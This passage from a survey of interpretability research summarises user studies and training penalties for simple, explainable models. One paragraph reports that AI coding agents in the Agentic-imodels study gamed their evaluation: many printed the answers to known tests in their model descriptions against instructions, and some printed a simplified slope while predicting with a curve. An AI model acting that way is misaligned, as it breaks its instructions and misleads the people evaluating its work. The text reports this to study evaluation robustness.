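Rules are not the only models whose size a designer can restrict. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a linear formula for apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total, all recruited on Mechanical Turk. The smaller version of the model used two features:

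price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The larger version added six features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the formula with its numbers, while others saw only which features the model used and the price it predicted. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. With one exception, the researchers picked apartments for which the two versions gave the same price after rounding, so apart from that apartment, the groups differed only in how the model was presented.

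In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and finally estimated the actual price. The table lists the main change to this procedure in each later experiment.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 | Experiment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People recruited** | 1,250 | 750 | 1,000 | 800 |
| **Main change** | – | Prices divided by ten | Own estimates before seeing the model | Half got a warning about unusual apartments; two features only |
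| **Predicting the model** | Best with two visible features | Same | Not tested | Not tested |
| **Following the model on ordinary apartments** | No significant difference between two visible and eight hidden features | Same | Same | Not tested |
| **Correcting an inflated price** | Worse with visible workings | Worse with visible workings | No significant difference | Worse with visible workings, unless people got the warning |

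As the researchers had expected, people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's output best. Surprisingly, people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, behind even those who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments that tested it. A designer who wants users to anticipate a model's output therefore has good reason to show a short formula, but showing a long one may make their predictions worse.

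Showing people the short formula did not make them follow the model more closely. Following it more closely would have helped them, because on ordinary apartments the model's predictions were more accurate than their adjusted ones. The researchers planned the first experiment to detect a difference of $50,000 between the groups, so they could have missed a smaller benefit. But the third experiment also found no significant difference in how far people moved from their first estimate towards the model's. Predicting a model and knowing when to accept its advice were separate abilities, as in Buçinca and colleagues' experiments with plates of food.

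The two formulas differed in more than their number of features. The longer one subtracted money for each additional room, to compensate for its weights on other features, which may have looked like a mistake. People with the shorter one could see that it ignored six facts about the apartment, and may have thought it too crude to trust. These details could account for some of the results, and the researchers warn that a different pair of features in the shorter formula might have changed them.

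### Visible workings and missed mistakes

To find out whether people notice a bad prediction, the researchers invented an apartment of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature formula values it at

3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

which is far too much, because the formula pays for every bathroom without considering how many people could live there. The apartment has no true price, but people who worked without a model gave lower estimates than people who had one. In the first two experiments, those who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not, although the formula contained the reason for the error.

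Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. The fourth experiment tested the explanation more directly by showing some participants a message in red that this apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again did worse without the message, but with it there was no significant difference on this apartment or on an even stranger one of only 350 square feet.

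This supports the explanation, though some disadvantage may have remained for the smaller apartment, where the p-value was 0.10. The remedy also requires a program that can recognise an unusual case and warn the user. Asking people for their own estimate first needs no such program, but the third experiment also changed several other things, including the number participants saw when they gave their final answer, so it is less certain that the early estimate helped.

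These results are not a reason to keep the formula secret. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues came up with the three-bathroom apartment by noticing how much weight the formula gave to bathrooms, and an auditor with a day to look for weaknesses can do the same. The participants, who had a series of prices to estimate, did not spot the problem this way. The researchers suggest hiding the model's workings until a user asks for them, but they had not tested this.

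The number of features mattered much less than visibility for catching the inflated price, and in the first experiment it had no significant effect. A designer who penalises the number of features can justify the penalty by how well people predict the model, but these experiments give little reason to expect users of the smaller model to catch more of its mistakes.

### When smaller is not better

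Some older research found advantages for larger models or fuller explanations. Kulesza and colleagues varied how complete a recommendation system's explanations were and found, according to Narayanan and colleagues, that completeness was important for building an accurate mental model of the system. An explanation that omits many of the reasons is quick to read, but readers can't learn those reasons from it.

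Lage and colleagues also cite a survey by Allahyari and Lavesson as evidence that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable. But the survey's results were mixed, and participants found larger models less understandable on at least one of its two datasets. Like the doctors' preference for longer decision trees, these results reflect what people thought of the models rather than how well they could use them.

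The length of an explanation also depends on its format. Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and rules in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). A decision table sets out combinations of conditions in a grid, often with more entries than a tree with the same content. According to a summary by Narayanan and colleagues, people judging credit applications preferred the tables and were more accurate with them. In an earlier experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, which used games, people preferred trees to tables. A count of rules or conditions is therefore a poor guide when the formats differ. It is safer for comparing decision sets with the same layout, as the alien experiments did.

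Lage and colleagues say it is unclear whether conflicting results about size come from different definitions of interpretability, different models, different tasks or different subjects. Differences in task seem to explain at least some of the conflict. Extra rules slow people down when they apply a model to one case, but people may need those rules to learn how the model behaves across many cases. If a bank's officers check individual refusals against a decision set, experiments support penalising lines and chunks. If the officers are supposed to learn from the decision set when to distrust the model, the bank would need a different experiment, and a shorter set might be worse.

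Lage and colleagues describe work by Bussone and colleagues on clinical decision-support systems, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but also led to overreliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented the overreliance but reduced trust.

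## From human measurements to a training penalty

An experiment on readers compares a handful of models, but training requires a score for every model considered. That score is Ω(M), the penalty in the objective L(M) + λ Ω(M). Researchers have connected it to human measurements in three ways. Some use measured effects as the weights in a formula, some devise a penalty and then test the resulting models on people, and some ask people to test candidate models during the search.

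### Weights taken from an experiment

The simplest formula is a weighted sum:

Ω(M) = Σ wₖ cₖ(M)

Here cₖ(M) counts one kind of complexity in the model, such as lines, and wₖ is the burden that one more unit places on a reader. The 2019 experiments with decision sets about aliens provide possible weights, in seconds. Averaging the recipe and medicine results gives

Ω(M) = 1.1 × lines + 2.0 × output terms per line + 6.0 × chunks + 1.4 × repetitions

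A new chunk adds 6.0/1.1 ≈ 5.5 times as much to this penalty as a new line. If L(M) is the error rate in percentage points and λ is 0.1, an extra line is worth adding if it reduces the error by more than 0.11 points, and an extra chunk if it reduces the error by more than 0.6 points.

This sum is only an illustration, because it depends on untested assumptions. Lines, chunks and repetition varied in separate experiments, so we can't tell from the data whether a chunk still adds six seconds in a ten-line decision set, where its definition may be harder to find. The sum also assumes that the fifth chunk adds no more time than the second, and that the ratio between the weights will be the same for the model's users as for the participants, although it changed between the group's two rounds of experiments. A designer could train with the weights from each round and check whether both sets select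 the same model.

The experiments do not determine λ either. Because this penalty is in seconds, λ is the amount of error a designer will accept to save a reader one second. Suppose a wrong lending decision costs a bank £2,000 on average and a loan officer's time costs £30 an hour. A new chunk that takes six seconds to read then costs 5p per decision, so it is worth adding if it corrects at least one decision in 40,000. If complexity only added reading time, the bank would have almost no reason to penalise it. A designer who sets λ much higher must believe that slow-to-read rules cause other harm, for instance that officers under pressure stop reading them. The alien experiments did not measure this, since reading the rules was the whole task.

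Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, fitted weights to human answers and then used them to search for models. They generated 1,000 random mathematical formulas and asked about them in an online survey. Some questions asked for a formula's output at given inputs, and others asked how it behaved as one variable changed. Each of the 334 respondents answered eight multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers grouped formulas with the same structural counts and multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence. They then fitted a linear formula to the 73 groups with at least ten answers:

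interpretability = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × functions − 4.5 × nesting

Size is the number of components in a formula, meaning its variables, constants and operations. Functions are operations beyond arithmetic, such as sine, and nesting is the length of the longest chain of functions applied one inside another. Adding "+ x" to a formula lowers the score by 0.9, because it adds two components, one of which is an operation. Applying a sine lowers the score by at least 4.1, as much as four or five such additions. A penalty on size alone would penalise the sine less than the addition, because the sine adds only one component.

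The four counts explained about half of the variation in the score for groups left out of the fitting. The score also mixes correctness with confidence, so the weights partly reflect how sure people felt.

Virgolin and colleagues used the formula in genetic programming, a search that mutates and recombines candidate formulas and keeps those with the best trade-offs between two objectives. One objective was prediction error, and the other was either estimated interpretability or, for comparison, size alone. Near the accurate end of the trade-off, the search using estimated interpretability had significantly lower error on new data than the search using size alone for nine of 13 datasets. The formulas it found were often longer but tended to contain fewer functions such as sine.

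Virgolin and colleagues judged the new formulas "arguably more interpretable" after inspecting examples themselves, but the survey respondents never saw these formulas. The accuracy results do not show whether the new formulas are more interpretable either, because the researchers compared formulas at the same relative position in each set of trade-offs, and two formulas at the same position can differ in readability.

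### A network that a small tree can imitate

A designer can also start from a guess about what people find easy. *Beyond Sparsity*, by Wu and colleagues, proposes tree regularisation, which penalises a neural network by the average number of tests each input goes through in a decision tree that imitates the network. If 80% of patients reach an output after two tests and 20% after seven, the penalty is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3. The researchers preferred this to the total number of branching points, which would penalise a tree for a few long branches that hardly any patients follow.

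This penalty is hard to train with. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the objective. Finding that direction requires the slope of the objective with respect to every parameter. Fitting a decision tree provides no such slope, because a small change in the network either leaves the tree unchanged or makes it jump to a different shape.

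Wu and colleagues get around this by training a second, much smaller network to estimate the penalty:

1. They take the main network's current parameters, W, and record its predictions on the training examples.
2. They fit a decision tree to those predictions, prune it and calculate the average path length, Ω(W).
3. They store W and Ω(W) as a pair, and repeat this as training changes W.
4. They train the second network to predict Ω(W) from W by minimising its squared error on the stored pairs.
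5. They use the second network's estimate as the penalty. It varies smoothly with W, so gradient descent can follow its slope.

Early in training there are few pairs, so the researchers add some from random parameters and from networks trained without the penalty. Later, the oldest pairs describe networks unlike the current one, so they keep only recent ones. On a speech dataset, one pass through the data took 3,977 seconds when it included retraining the second network, compared with 2,116 seconds under an L2 penalty. Retraining once every 25 passes reduced the average to 2,191 seconds per pass.

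Tree regularisation produces networks that small decision trees can imitate. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. On records from 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, networks trained with tree regularisation had AUCs 0.05 to 0.1 higher than networks trained with L1 or L2 penalties at average path lengths of 2 to 10. They also usually did better than a decision tree trained directly on the data.

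It is less certain that people can use these networks more easily. Wu and colleagues say that the networks are easier for people to simulate, but their evidence is the path length itself. They consider paths of up to 25 tests short enough to work through by hand, but report no experiment in which people did so. They did show trees to a clinician who specialises in sepsis. The clinician found it sensible that the tree for mechanical ventilation used measures of breathing, but the tree for deaths in hospital gave a high risk to some young patients without organ failure and a low risk to some with it.

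This reaction could have exposed a fault in the network, which is what an explanation is for. But the tree only imitates the network, so some of the strange predictions may have come from the tree alone. Across the tasks, trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases. The lowest figure was for deaths in hospital, in a network half the size of the one the clinician considered. A short path therefore needs a separate check for faithfulness to the network.

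A single small tree may also be too crude for the problem. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (2019), Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues divide the inputs into regions that experts already recognise, such as surgical and non-surgical patients, and encourage the network to resemble a small tree within each one. This gives the network more freedom, but a reader must first know which region a patient belongs to.

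### A penalty for misleading local explanations

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019) tested their penalty on people in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*. Their method, ExpO, leaves the model complex but trains it so that tools such as LIME can explain it better. LIME fits a linear formula g to the model f around one input x. If f bends sharply there, no linear formula can describe it well.

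They consider two measures of explanation quality:

Fidelity: the average of (g(x′) − f(x′))² over inputs x′ near x

Stability: the average of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖² over the same inputs

Here e(x) is the explanation at x, written as a list of numbers. Fidelity is faithfulness within a small neighbourhood, and stability measures how much the explanation changes between similar inputs. Lower values are better for both.

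Running LIME at every training step would be slow, and the program might not be able to calculate gradients through it, so the fidelity penalty uses a substitute. The program samples points around each training example, finds the model's output at each, fits a straight line to the outputs by least squares, and adds the average squared gap between the line and the outputs to the objective. For example, suppose the sampled points are −1, 0 and 1. If the outputs are −10, 0 and 10, a line fits them perfectly, so the penalty is zero even though the line is steep. If the outputs are 1, 0 and 1, the best line is flat at 2/3 and the penalty is 2/9.

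The fidelity penalty works differently from penalties that make the parameters small or sparse. In Plumb and colleagues' tests, ordinary L1 and L2 penalties had no significant effect on any of the explanation metrics. The fidelity penalty typically improved the metrics by at least a quarter, and often by more than half, across seven regression datasets, while prediction error stayed about the same or fell slightly. It also shortened one explanation of a house price, because several features had no effect after rounding.

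There is less evidence for the stability penalty, which discourages the model's output from changing much near each example. Plumb and colleagues tried it on images of handwritten digits, where accuracy stayed at 99% and the stability score fell from 6.94 to 0.0008. They judged the resulting saliency maps by eye and did not test them on users.

People often ask what to change to get a better output from a model. For the user study, the researchers gave a simplified version of this problem to 60 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw a house's features and had to raise the model's predicted price into a target range. At each step they changed one feature by a fixed amount, then saw the new price and a new explanation. The normal model and the ExpO model appeared side by side, in random left-right order, with the same starting house. The researchers hid the features' names so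 that participants couldn't rely on knowing what makes houses expensive.

Each person completed five rounds. The researchers removed anyone with a round in the top 1% for number of steps, which they took as a sign of random clicking, and kept 54 people.

| | Normal model | ExpO model | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to reach the target | 11.45 | 8.00 | – |
| Which explanations were more useful? | 11 people | 28 people | 15 people |
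| Which better matched your expectations? | 11 people | 26 people | 17 people |

Participants needed 30% fewer steps with the ExpO model (p = 0.001). A simple program that chose features using only the explanations also reached the target faster, which suggests that the explanations contained more usable information rather than just looking better.

The number of steps is an imperfect measure, though, because it also depends on how far each change moves the price. Some participants preferred the normal model because its larger numbers made the target easier to hit, and Plumb and colleagues think its erratic jumps sometimes landed in the range by luck. The task also closely matches the fidelity metric, which measures how well an explanation predicts the effect of small changes. Participants had to make small changes and rely on those predictions. The study gives a lender reason to use this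 penalty if applicants will use explanations to improve their applications, but it does not show that the penalty would help a loan officer catch more bad refusals.

### People inside the search

A designer who does not trust any formula can measure how people perform with the candidate models. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage and colleagues do this by estimating the prior from response times. Each measurement requires a user study, so their method is designed to find a good model with as few studies as possible.

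The first step of the search involves no human subjects. The researchers trained 500 decision trees to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and 500 more to predict from census data whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. They varied the training settings to get different trees, and considered only those with an accuracy of at least 95% on the mushrooms or 80% on the census data. Extra accuracy above the threshold brings no advantage, so the designer has to choose a minimum accuracy, which may be easier than choosing λ.

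People then do forward simulation with one of the remaining trees. For an input x, the model's score is

score(x, M) = T − average response time, or 0 if the average is longer than T

where T is a cap that excludes implausibly slow answers. With a cap of 60 seconds, a model that takes people 20 seconds on average scores 40. The prior p(M) is proportional to the average score over all inputs, which the researchers estimate from a few sampled ones.

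To choose the next model, they use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown value from the values of similar cases and also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Here, two trees are similar if they give similar importance to the same features. The next tree to test is the one with the lowest value of

μ(M) − κ σ(M)

where μ is the predicted response time, σ is its uncertainty and κ is 1. Suppose tree A has a predicted time of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and tree B has 23 seconds with an uncertainty of 8. Their values are 18 and 15, so people test tree B next. It looks slower, but so little is known about it that it could turn out to be much faster.

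Nobody can simulate a neural network directly, so the program fits a small tree to the network's behaviour around each input, and people would simulate that tree. If the network gives the same output throughout the neighbourhood, the input gets the full score because there is nothing to work out. The researchers tried this version only in simulations.

### Simulations with four proxies

Before recruiting anyone, Lage and colleagues ran simulations to check whether human measurements were worth collecting. They used four proxy metrics: the average path length, the average number of different features on a path, the number of nodes in the tree, and the number of features used anywhere in the tree. In each simulation, they treated one proxy as the true human score and checked where its best model ranked under another proxy. The two could disagree widely, so a designer who penalised the wrong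 one could have missed the best model.

People can answer only a few questions, so their scores contain sampling error. The researchers simulated this by calculating the right proxy on a small sample of inputs. This often picked a better model than calculating the wrong proxy on the full set, although the neural networks needed larger samples. They also ran the whole search 100 times for each proxy, testing ten models per run. The search found better models than drawing ten at random.

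These simulations support using a rough measure of the quantity of interest over an exact measure of a different one. But a proxy gives the same value each time, whereas people differ from one another and from day to day. Because the simulated searches lacked this variation, the method would probably be less efficient with real participants.

### Ten rounds with researchers

Lage and colleagues then ran the search with machine-learning graduate students and postdocs, seven for the census data and nine for the mushroom data. In each of ten rounds, everyone answered eight questions about the same tree, and their average response time determined which tree came next. For comparison, participants also took two more quizzes on trees that did best on a proxy.

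Response times fell over the rounds and became similar to those for the best proxy trees. The search arrived at a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on the mushroom data, and at one with the fewest features on the census data. The search had no access to these counts, so Lage and colleagues suggest that different kinds of simplicity matter on different datasets.

That conclusion is tentative. The differences in response time were not statistically significant, and each dataset had only one run, so another group of seven or nine people might have led the search to a different result. Participants also had more practice by the later rounds. To estimate the effect of practice, the researchers had one person take the same quiz ten times, and that person became only about two seconds faster. They consider that small compared with the differences between trees, but a test on one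 person is weak evidence for ruling practice out.

Even if the pattern is real, the search did not clearly beat the proxies. A designer who had chosen the shortest mushroom tree and the census tree with the fewest features would have done about as well without any user study. But the designer would not have known in advance which proxy to use for which dataset. Human measurements may therefore be most useful for choosing between proxies. Training can then optimise the chosen proxy without further user studies.

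### The cost of noisy participants

The researchers had hoped to use Mechanical Turk. But the search runs over several rounds, and it is difficult to call the same workers back each time, so each tree would have had different participants. In a pilot, 33 people averaged 31.6 seconds per question (standard error 3.0) with a tree of medium path length, and 24 people averaged 30.9 seconds (standard error 2.3) with a tree of long path length.

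The difference therefore has a standard error of √(3.0² + 2.3²), or about 3.8 seconds. The pilot could clearly show a difference between the two trees only if it was roughly 7.5 seconds or more. A full search with samples of this size would have cost around $1,000, and detecting smaller differences would have cost more. Lage and colleagues concluded that the workers varied too much for the method to be worth the money.

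The students and postdocs varied less because the same people tested every tree. The researchers recommend testing with a model's eventual users, who should know the task better and have more patience. A hospital with a dozen willing nurses could do this, but a lender whose explanations go to the general public would have the same problem as the pilot.

### Choices in place of timed answers

Another way to reduce the human effort is to ask an easier question. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021), in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, show the user two formulas at a time and ask which is more interpretable. Each answer updates a small neural network that estimates this user's preferences, and those estimates guide a genetic search as it runs. The program shows the formulas whose estimates are least certain, so that each answer is more informative.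 A run takes about ten minutes.

Sixty-one engineering students used the system on data about house prices, credit applications or both. At the end, without knowing which were which, they compared formulas from their own run with equally accurate ones from searches that used either a size penalty or the penalty fitted to the 2020 survey. Among the more complex formulas, the students preferred their own to those from the survey penalty by about 15% for houses and 10% for credit. They also preferred their own to those from the size penalty by about 20% for houses, but for credit they preferred the size penalty's by about 7%. Among simpler formulas, the method made little difference.

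The students' rankings were usually similar, although some pairs of students disagreed strongly. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 is the average for unrelated rankings, two students typically differed by about 0.13. The students' rankings differed from the survey penalty's by about 0.20 and from rankings by size by about 0.25. One shared penalty might therefore serve most users, and the survey penalty might be closer to it than size is. But every student's estimator first learned from the survey penalty, which would make the estimators resemble both that penalty and one another.

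The students also only stated preferences and did not have to calculate anything. They saw variables with names such as x₁₂ and did not know what these meant. In the experiments with plates of food, people preferred the explanations that helped them less when the AI was wrong. A search guided by preferences could therefore lead to formulas that look simple but do not help anyone use the model. Virgolin and colleagues want to repeat the work with experts in the subject of the data, who could judge what a formula means as well as how it looks.

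### When training exploits the penalty

A penalty supported by an experiment may still fail when a designer trains with it. The experiment shows that, among the models people saw, those with lower penalties were easier to use. Training searches for any model with a low penalty, including models unlike those in the experiment.

The weights from the alien experiments show how this could happen. The researchers varied the number of lines but not the number of conditions on the left of each rule, so the weighted sum contains no term for long conditions. The three-line lending model from earlier could therefore become a single line:

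Approve if (income is above £40,000 and there are no missed payments) or savings are larger than the loan or (there is a guarantor and at most one missed payment).

The predictions are the same and the reader still has to check three alternatives, but the penalty for lines falls from 3.3 seconds to 1.1. An algorithm that could write rules in this form would do so whenever possible. The designer could add a term for conditions, but would need another experiment to find its weight, and the search might then exploit something else the penalty leaves out.

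The survey-based search also allowed functions that the survey had not covered. Respondents had seen formulas with powers, square roots, sines and cosines, but the search could use exponentials and logarithms too. The penalty treats an exponential like any other function, though nobody had measured how hard people find exponentials.

Plumb and colleagues argue that fidelity and stability remain good proxies even after training has optimised them. Their user study gives some evidence for this in the case of fidelity, since participants worked with a model trained with the penalty. But it compared only one ExpO model with one normal model. In the main experiments, the penalty had at most a tenth of the weight of the ordinary loss, and the researchers chose the weight that gave the best predictions. Measuring people's performance at several weights would show whether the benefit continues, levels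 off or reverses as the penalty gets stronger.

*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows what stronger optimisation can do when a language model replaces the human reader. AI coding agents repeatedly rewrite a prediction method to make it both more accurate and easier for a language model to interpret. The language model reads a printed description of the trained model and answers questions such as what the trained model would predict for a given input, or which input would produce a given output. The tests draw on earlier experiments with people, but a program can run them after every change.

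The agents had access to 43 of the 200 tests while they worked. Some of their methods scored well on these but much worse on the 157 that the researchers had held back. Many of these methods printed the answers to the known tests in their descriptions, although the agents had been instructed not to do this. The other methods' performance carried over to the new tests, with a correlation of 0.65 between the two scores. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers calculated it after removing the methods with the largest gaps between the scores.

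Held-back tests can reveal copied answers, but they may not reveal an oversimplified description. Some of the successful methods print a single slope for a feature but predict with a more complicated curve. A reader could answer many questions correctly from the slope and still be wrong where the curve bends. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures interpretability for people, and suggest user studies to find out.

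Other recent projects also rely on human judgements, but collect them outside training. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes computed measures of how clear a model's internal concepts are, and compares them with human perception in user studies. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes neural networks that use only a few features or sub-networks for each prediction, and a study of how users perceive them. Its designers chose sparsity themselves, as Wu and colleagues chose path length. The same risk of exploitation arises when developers train language models to write solutions that people can check, since a solution can become more convincing without becoming more correct.

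Testing people during the search keeps it from choosing a model just because a formula rates it highly. But a search that tests many trees may pick one that was fastest only by luck, so a designer should test the winning model again, with new participants and new inputs, before relying on its score. A model trained with a weighted formula or a penalty such as ExpO should also be tested this way, since the earlier experiments did not include that model.

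## Explanation formats compared by how well people predict the model

After training, a designer can no longer apply a regulariser but can still choose an explanation format. Several experiments have compared formats by how well people predict the model's behaviour after seeing each one. Most used small or old models, and the format that did best on one dataset was often no better than no explanation on another.

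### Five methods on film reviews and income records

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five explanation methods on two neural network tasks. One task was to judge whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and the other was to predict from personal details whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics.

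For forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. They never saw explanations for the new inputs, so the explanations could not reveal the answers. For counterfactual simulation, they saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the output for the edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

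The researchers chose inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them. Someone who ignored the model and judged each review correctly would therefore have scored only 50% in forward simulation. Before seeing explanations, participants averaged 63% on the reviews and 71% on the income records. The table shows how many percentage points they gained afterwards, with 95% margins.

| Method | What participants saw | Reviews | Income records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
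|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Five features and their weights | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | A rule that makes the same output very likely | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | A similar example and the features that matched | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | Step-by-step edits that change the output | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
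| Composite | All four combined | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only LIME's gain on income records (p = 0.014) and the prototypes' gain in counterfactual simulation (p = 0.032) are statistically significant, and even these are doubtful. The last two columns contain the same answers as the two before them, grouped by task instead of by dataset, so each grouping involves ten comparisons. Neither gain would pass the threshold of 0.005 that a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons requires. But each method had only about four participants per dataset, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of several points. It is a poor basis for ranking the five methods, but it shows that a large benefit is not guaranteed. The prototypes' uneven results are also a reason to use both tasks, as *Rules or Weights?* (2026) does to compare rules with feature weights.

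Colin and colleagues object that every participant worked without explanations first and with them second, so practice could have raised the later scores. A control group that studied the examples twice without explanations would have shown how much scores rise from practice alone. The objection matters less for comparisons between methods, since all participants had the same practice. But the prototype method is harder to compare with the others because it is itself a neural network, so the participants who used it were predicting a different model.

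An explanation of one output can fail to help people predict the next, as one of the edited reviews shows. The model had classed the original review as positive, and Anchor gave the single word "bittersweet" as the condition for this. The edited review replaced that word with "teary", so the rule no longer applied and didn't help participants. LIME gave small weights to the words that had changed, which wrongly suggested that the output would stay positive. After seeing explanations, participants got 7 of 13 answers right.

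Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. LIME and the composite got the highest ratings, though the composite did not clearly help people predict the model. On the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 (out of 7) was associated with a change in prediction accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. Choosing a format by its ratings would therefore have been little better than choosing at random.

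### Heatmaps on three image tasks

Colin and colleagues avoided the practice problem by giving each person only one kind of explanation. They recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed data from about 30 per group for each task. Six groups saw heatmaps from different feature-attribution methods, and one group saw no explanation. A placebo group saw maps of whatever stood out in the picture, drawn by a program with no access to the model.

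In each of three rounds, participants studied five images and then made predictions for seven new ones without explanations. They could look back at the studied images during the test because some of Hase and Bansal's participants had found it hard to remember what they had learned.

The tasks represented three reasons for wanting an explanation. In one, the model used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves, and participants had to discover this bias. In another, the model distinguished two families of leaves that lay people cannot tell apart. In the last, the model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to learn when it would make mistakes. The table shows each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without explanations. Asterisks mark significant improvements.

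| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the last husky test, people who had trained with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 84% of the model's outputs, compared with 63% for those without explanations. But the benefit depended on the task. Saliency tied for worst on the huskies and for best on the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes. SmoothGrad was the only method that clearly helped on two tasks.

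The asterisks only compare each method with no explanation, so they give no reason to prefer Integrated Gradients (1.11), which has one on the leaves task, to Grad-CAM (1.10), which does not. The placebo group did slightly worse than the group without explanations on two tasks and slightly better on the other, which is weak evidence for Colin and colleagues' conclusion that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

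Low faithfulness did not explain why the heatmaps failed on the foxes. By the deletion test, the fox heatmaps were no less faithful than the others. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful. Visual complexity, estimated by compressing the heatmaps, did not explain the failure either.

The fox task differed from the others in how similar the highlighted regions of the two species looked. A heatmap shows which regions the model used, but not which features within them mattered. If it highlights the ears of both species, people still don't know which ear shape the model classifies as a kit fox. Baer and colleagues' participants had the same difficulty with curves, and many stayed near chance even though the heatmaps were fully correct. This account is plausible, but it rests on three tasks, and the fox task differed in other ways too.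 Predicting a model that has learned a simple shortcut may just be easier than predicting one that is confused.

### Choosing among four explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) left the explanations on screen and asked people to choose between them, whereas Colin and colleagues did not show explanations of the test images. Participants saw a photograph of a bird and four explanations, each for a different species, and picked the species they thought was correct. The researchers hid the species' names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

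They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, covering four methods. Grad-CAM adds a heatmap to an ordinary classifier. The other three are classifiers designed to be interpretable. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image, ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with typical parts from training images, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree. For Grad-CAM and BagNet, participants also picked the species they thought the model had chosen. The margins below are 95% intervals calculated from the reported standard deviations.

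| Bird photographs | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the correct species, model right | 71% ± 9 | 46% ± 8 | 55% ± 9 | 34% ± 5 |
| Picked the correct species, model wrong | 26% ± 6 | 32% ± 6 | – | – |
| Picked the model's output, model wrong | 54% ± 8 | 30% ± 7 | – | – |

When the model was wrong, people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps identified its output about half the time, but they identified the correct species no more often than by guessing. The heatmaps gave them some information about the model's choice but didn't help them judge whether it was right.

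In a separate task, people saw one output with its explanation and judged whether the output was correct. They believed 72% of correct outputs and 67% of wrong ones with Grad-CAM, compared with 73% and 54% with ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet helped people reject more of the wrong outputs than Grad-CAM did, by 14 percentage points, give or take 12, although Grad-CAM had done better when people chose among four explanations.

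Participants got 86.5% of answers right on a simple example tree, so ProtoTree's low score may not count against decision trees in general. The actual tree has 511 branching points, which overwhelmed people in a pilot, so Kim and colleagues showed the model's path and left only the last two decisions to participants. Colin and colleagues think this kind of simplification makes comparisons unfair, because an evaluation should measure the effect of complexity. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) says that the displays did not reflect how prototype models reach a decision, since they sorted the prototypes by class and hid the similarity values. Given both criticisms, the scores apply only to the displays that Kim and colleagues built, and people would probably find the full ProtoTree even harder to predict.

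### Matching concepts

Concept explanations are meant to show what a network detects in an image, which heatmaps leave out. They break down what the network has learned into recurring patterns, such as eyes or striped fur, and illustrate each one with patches from several images.

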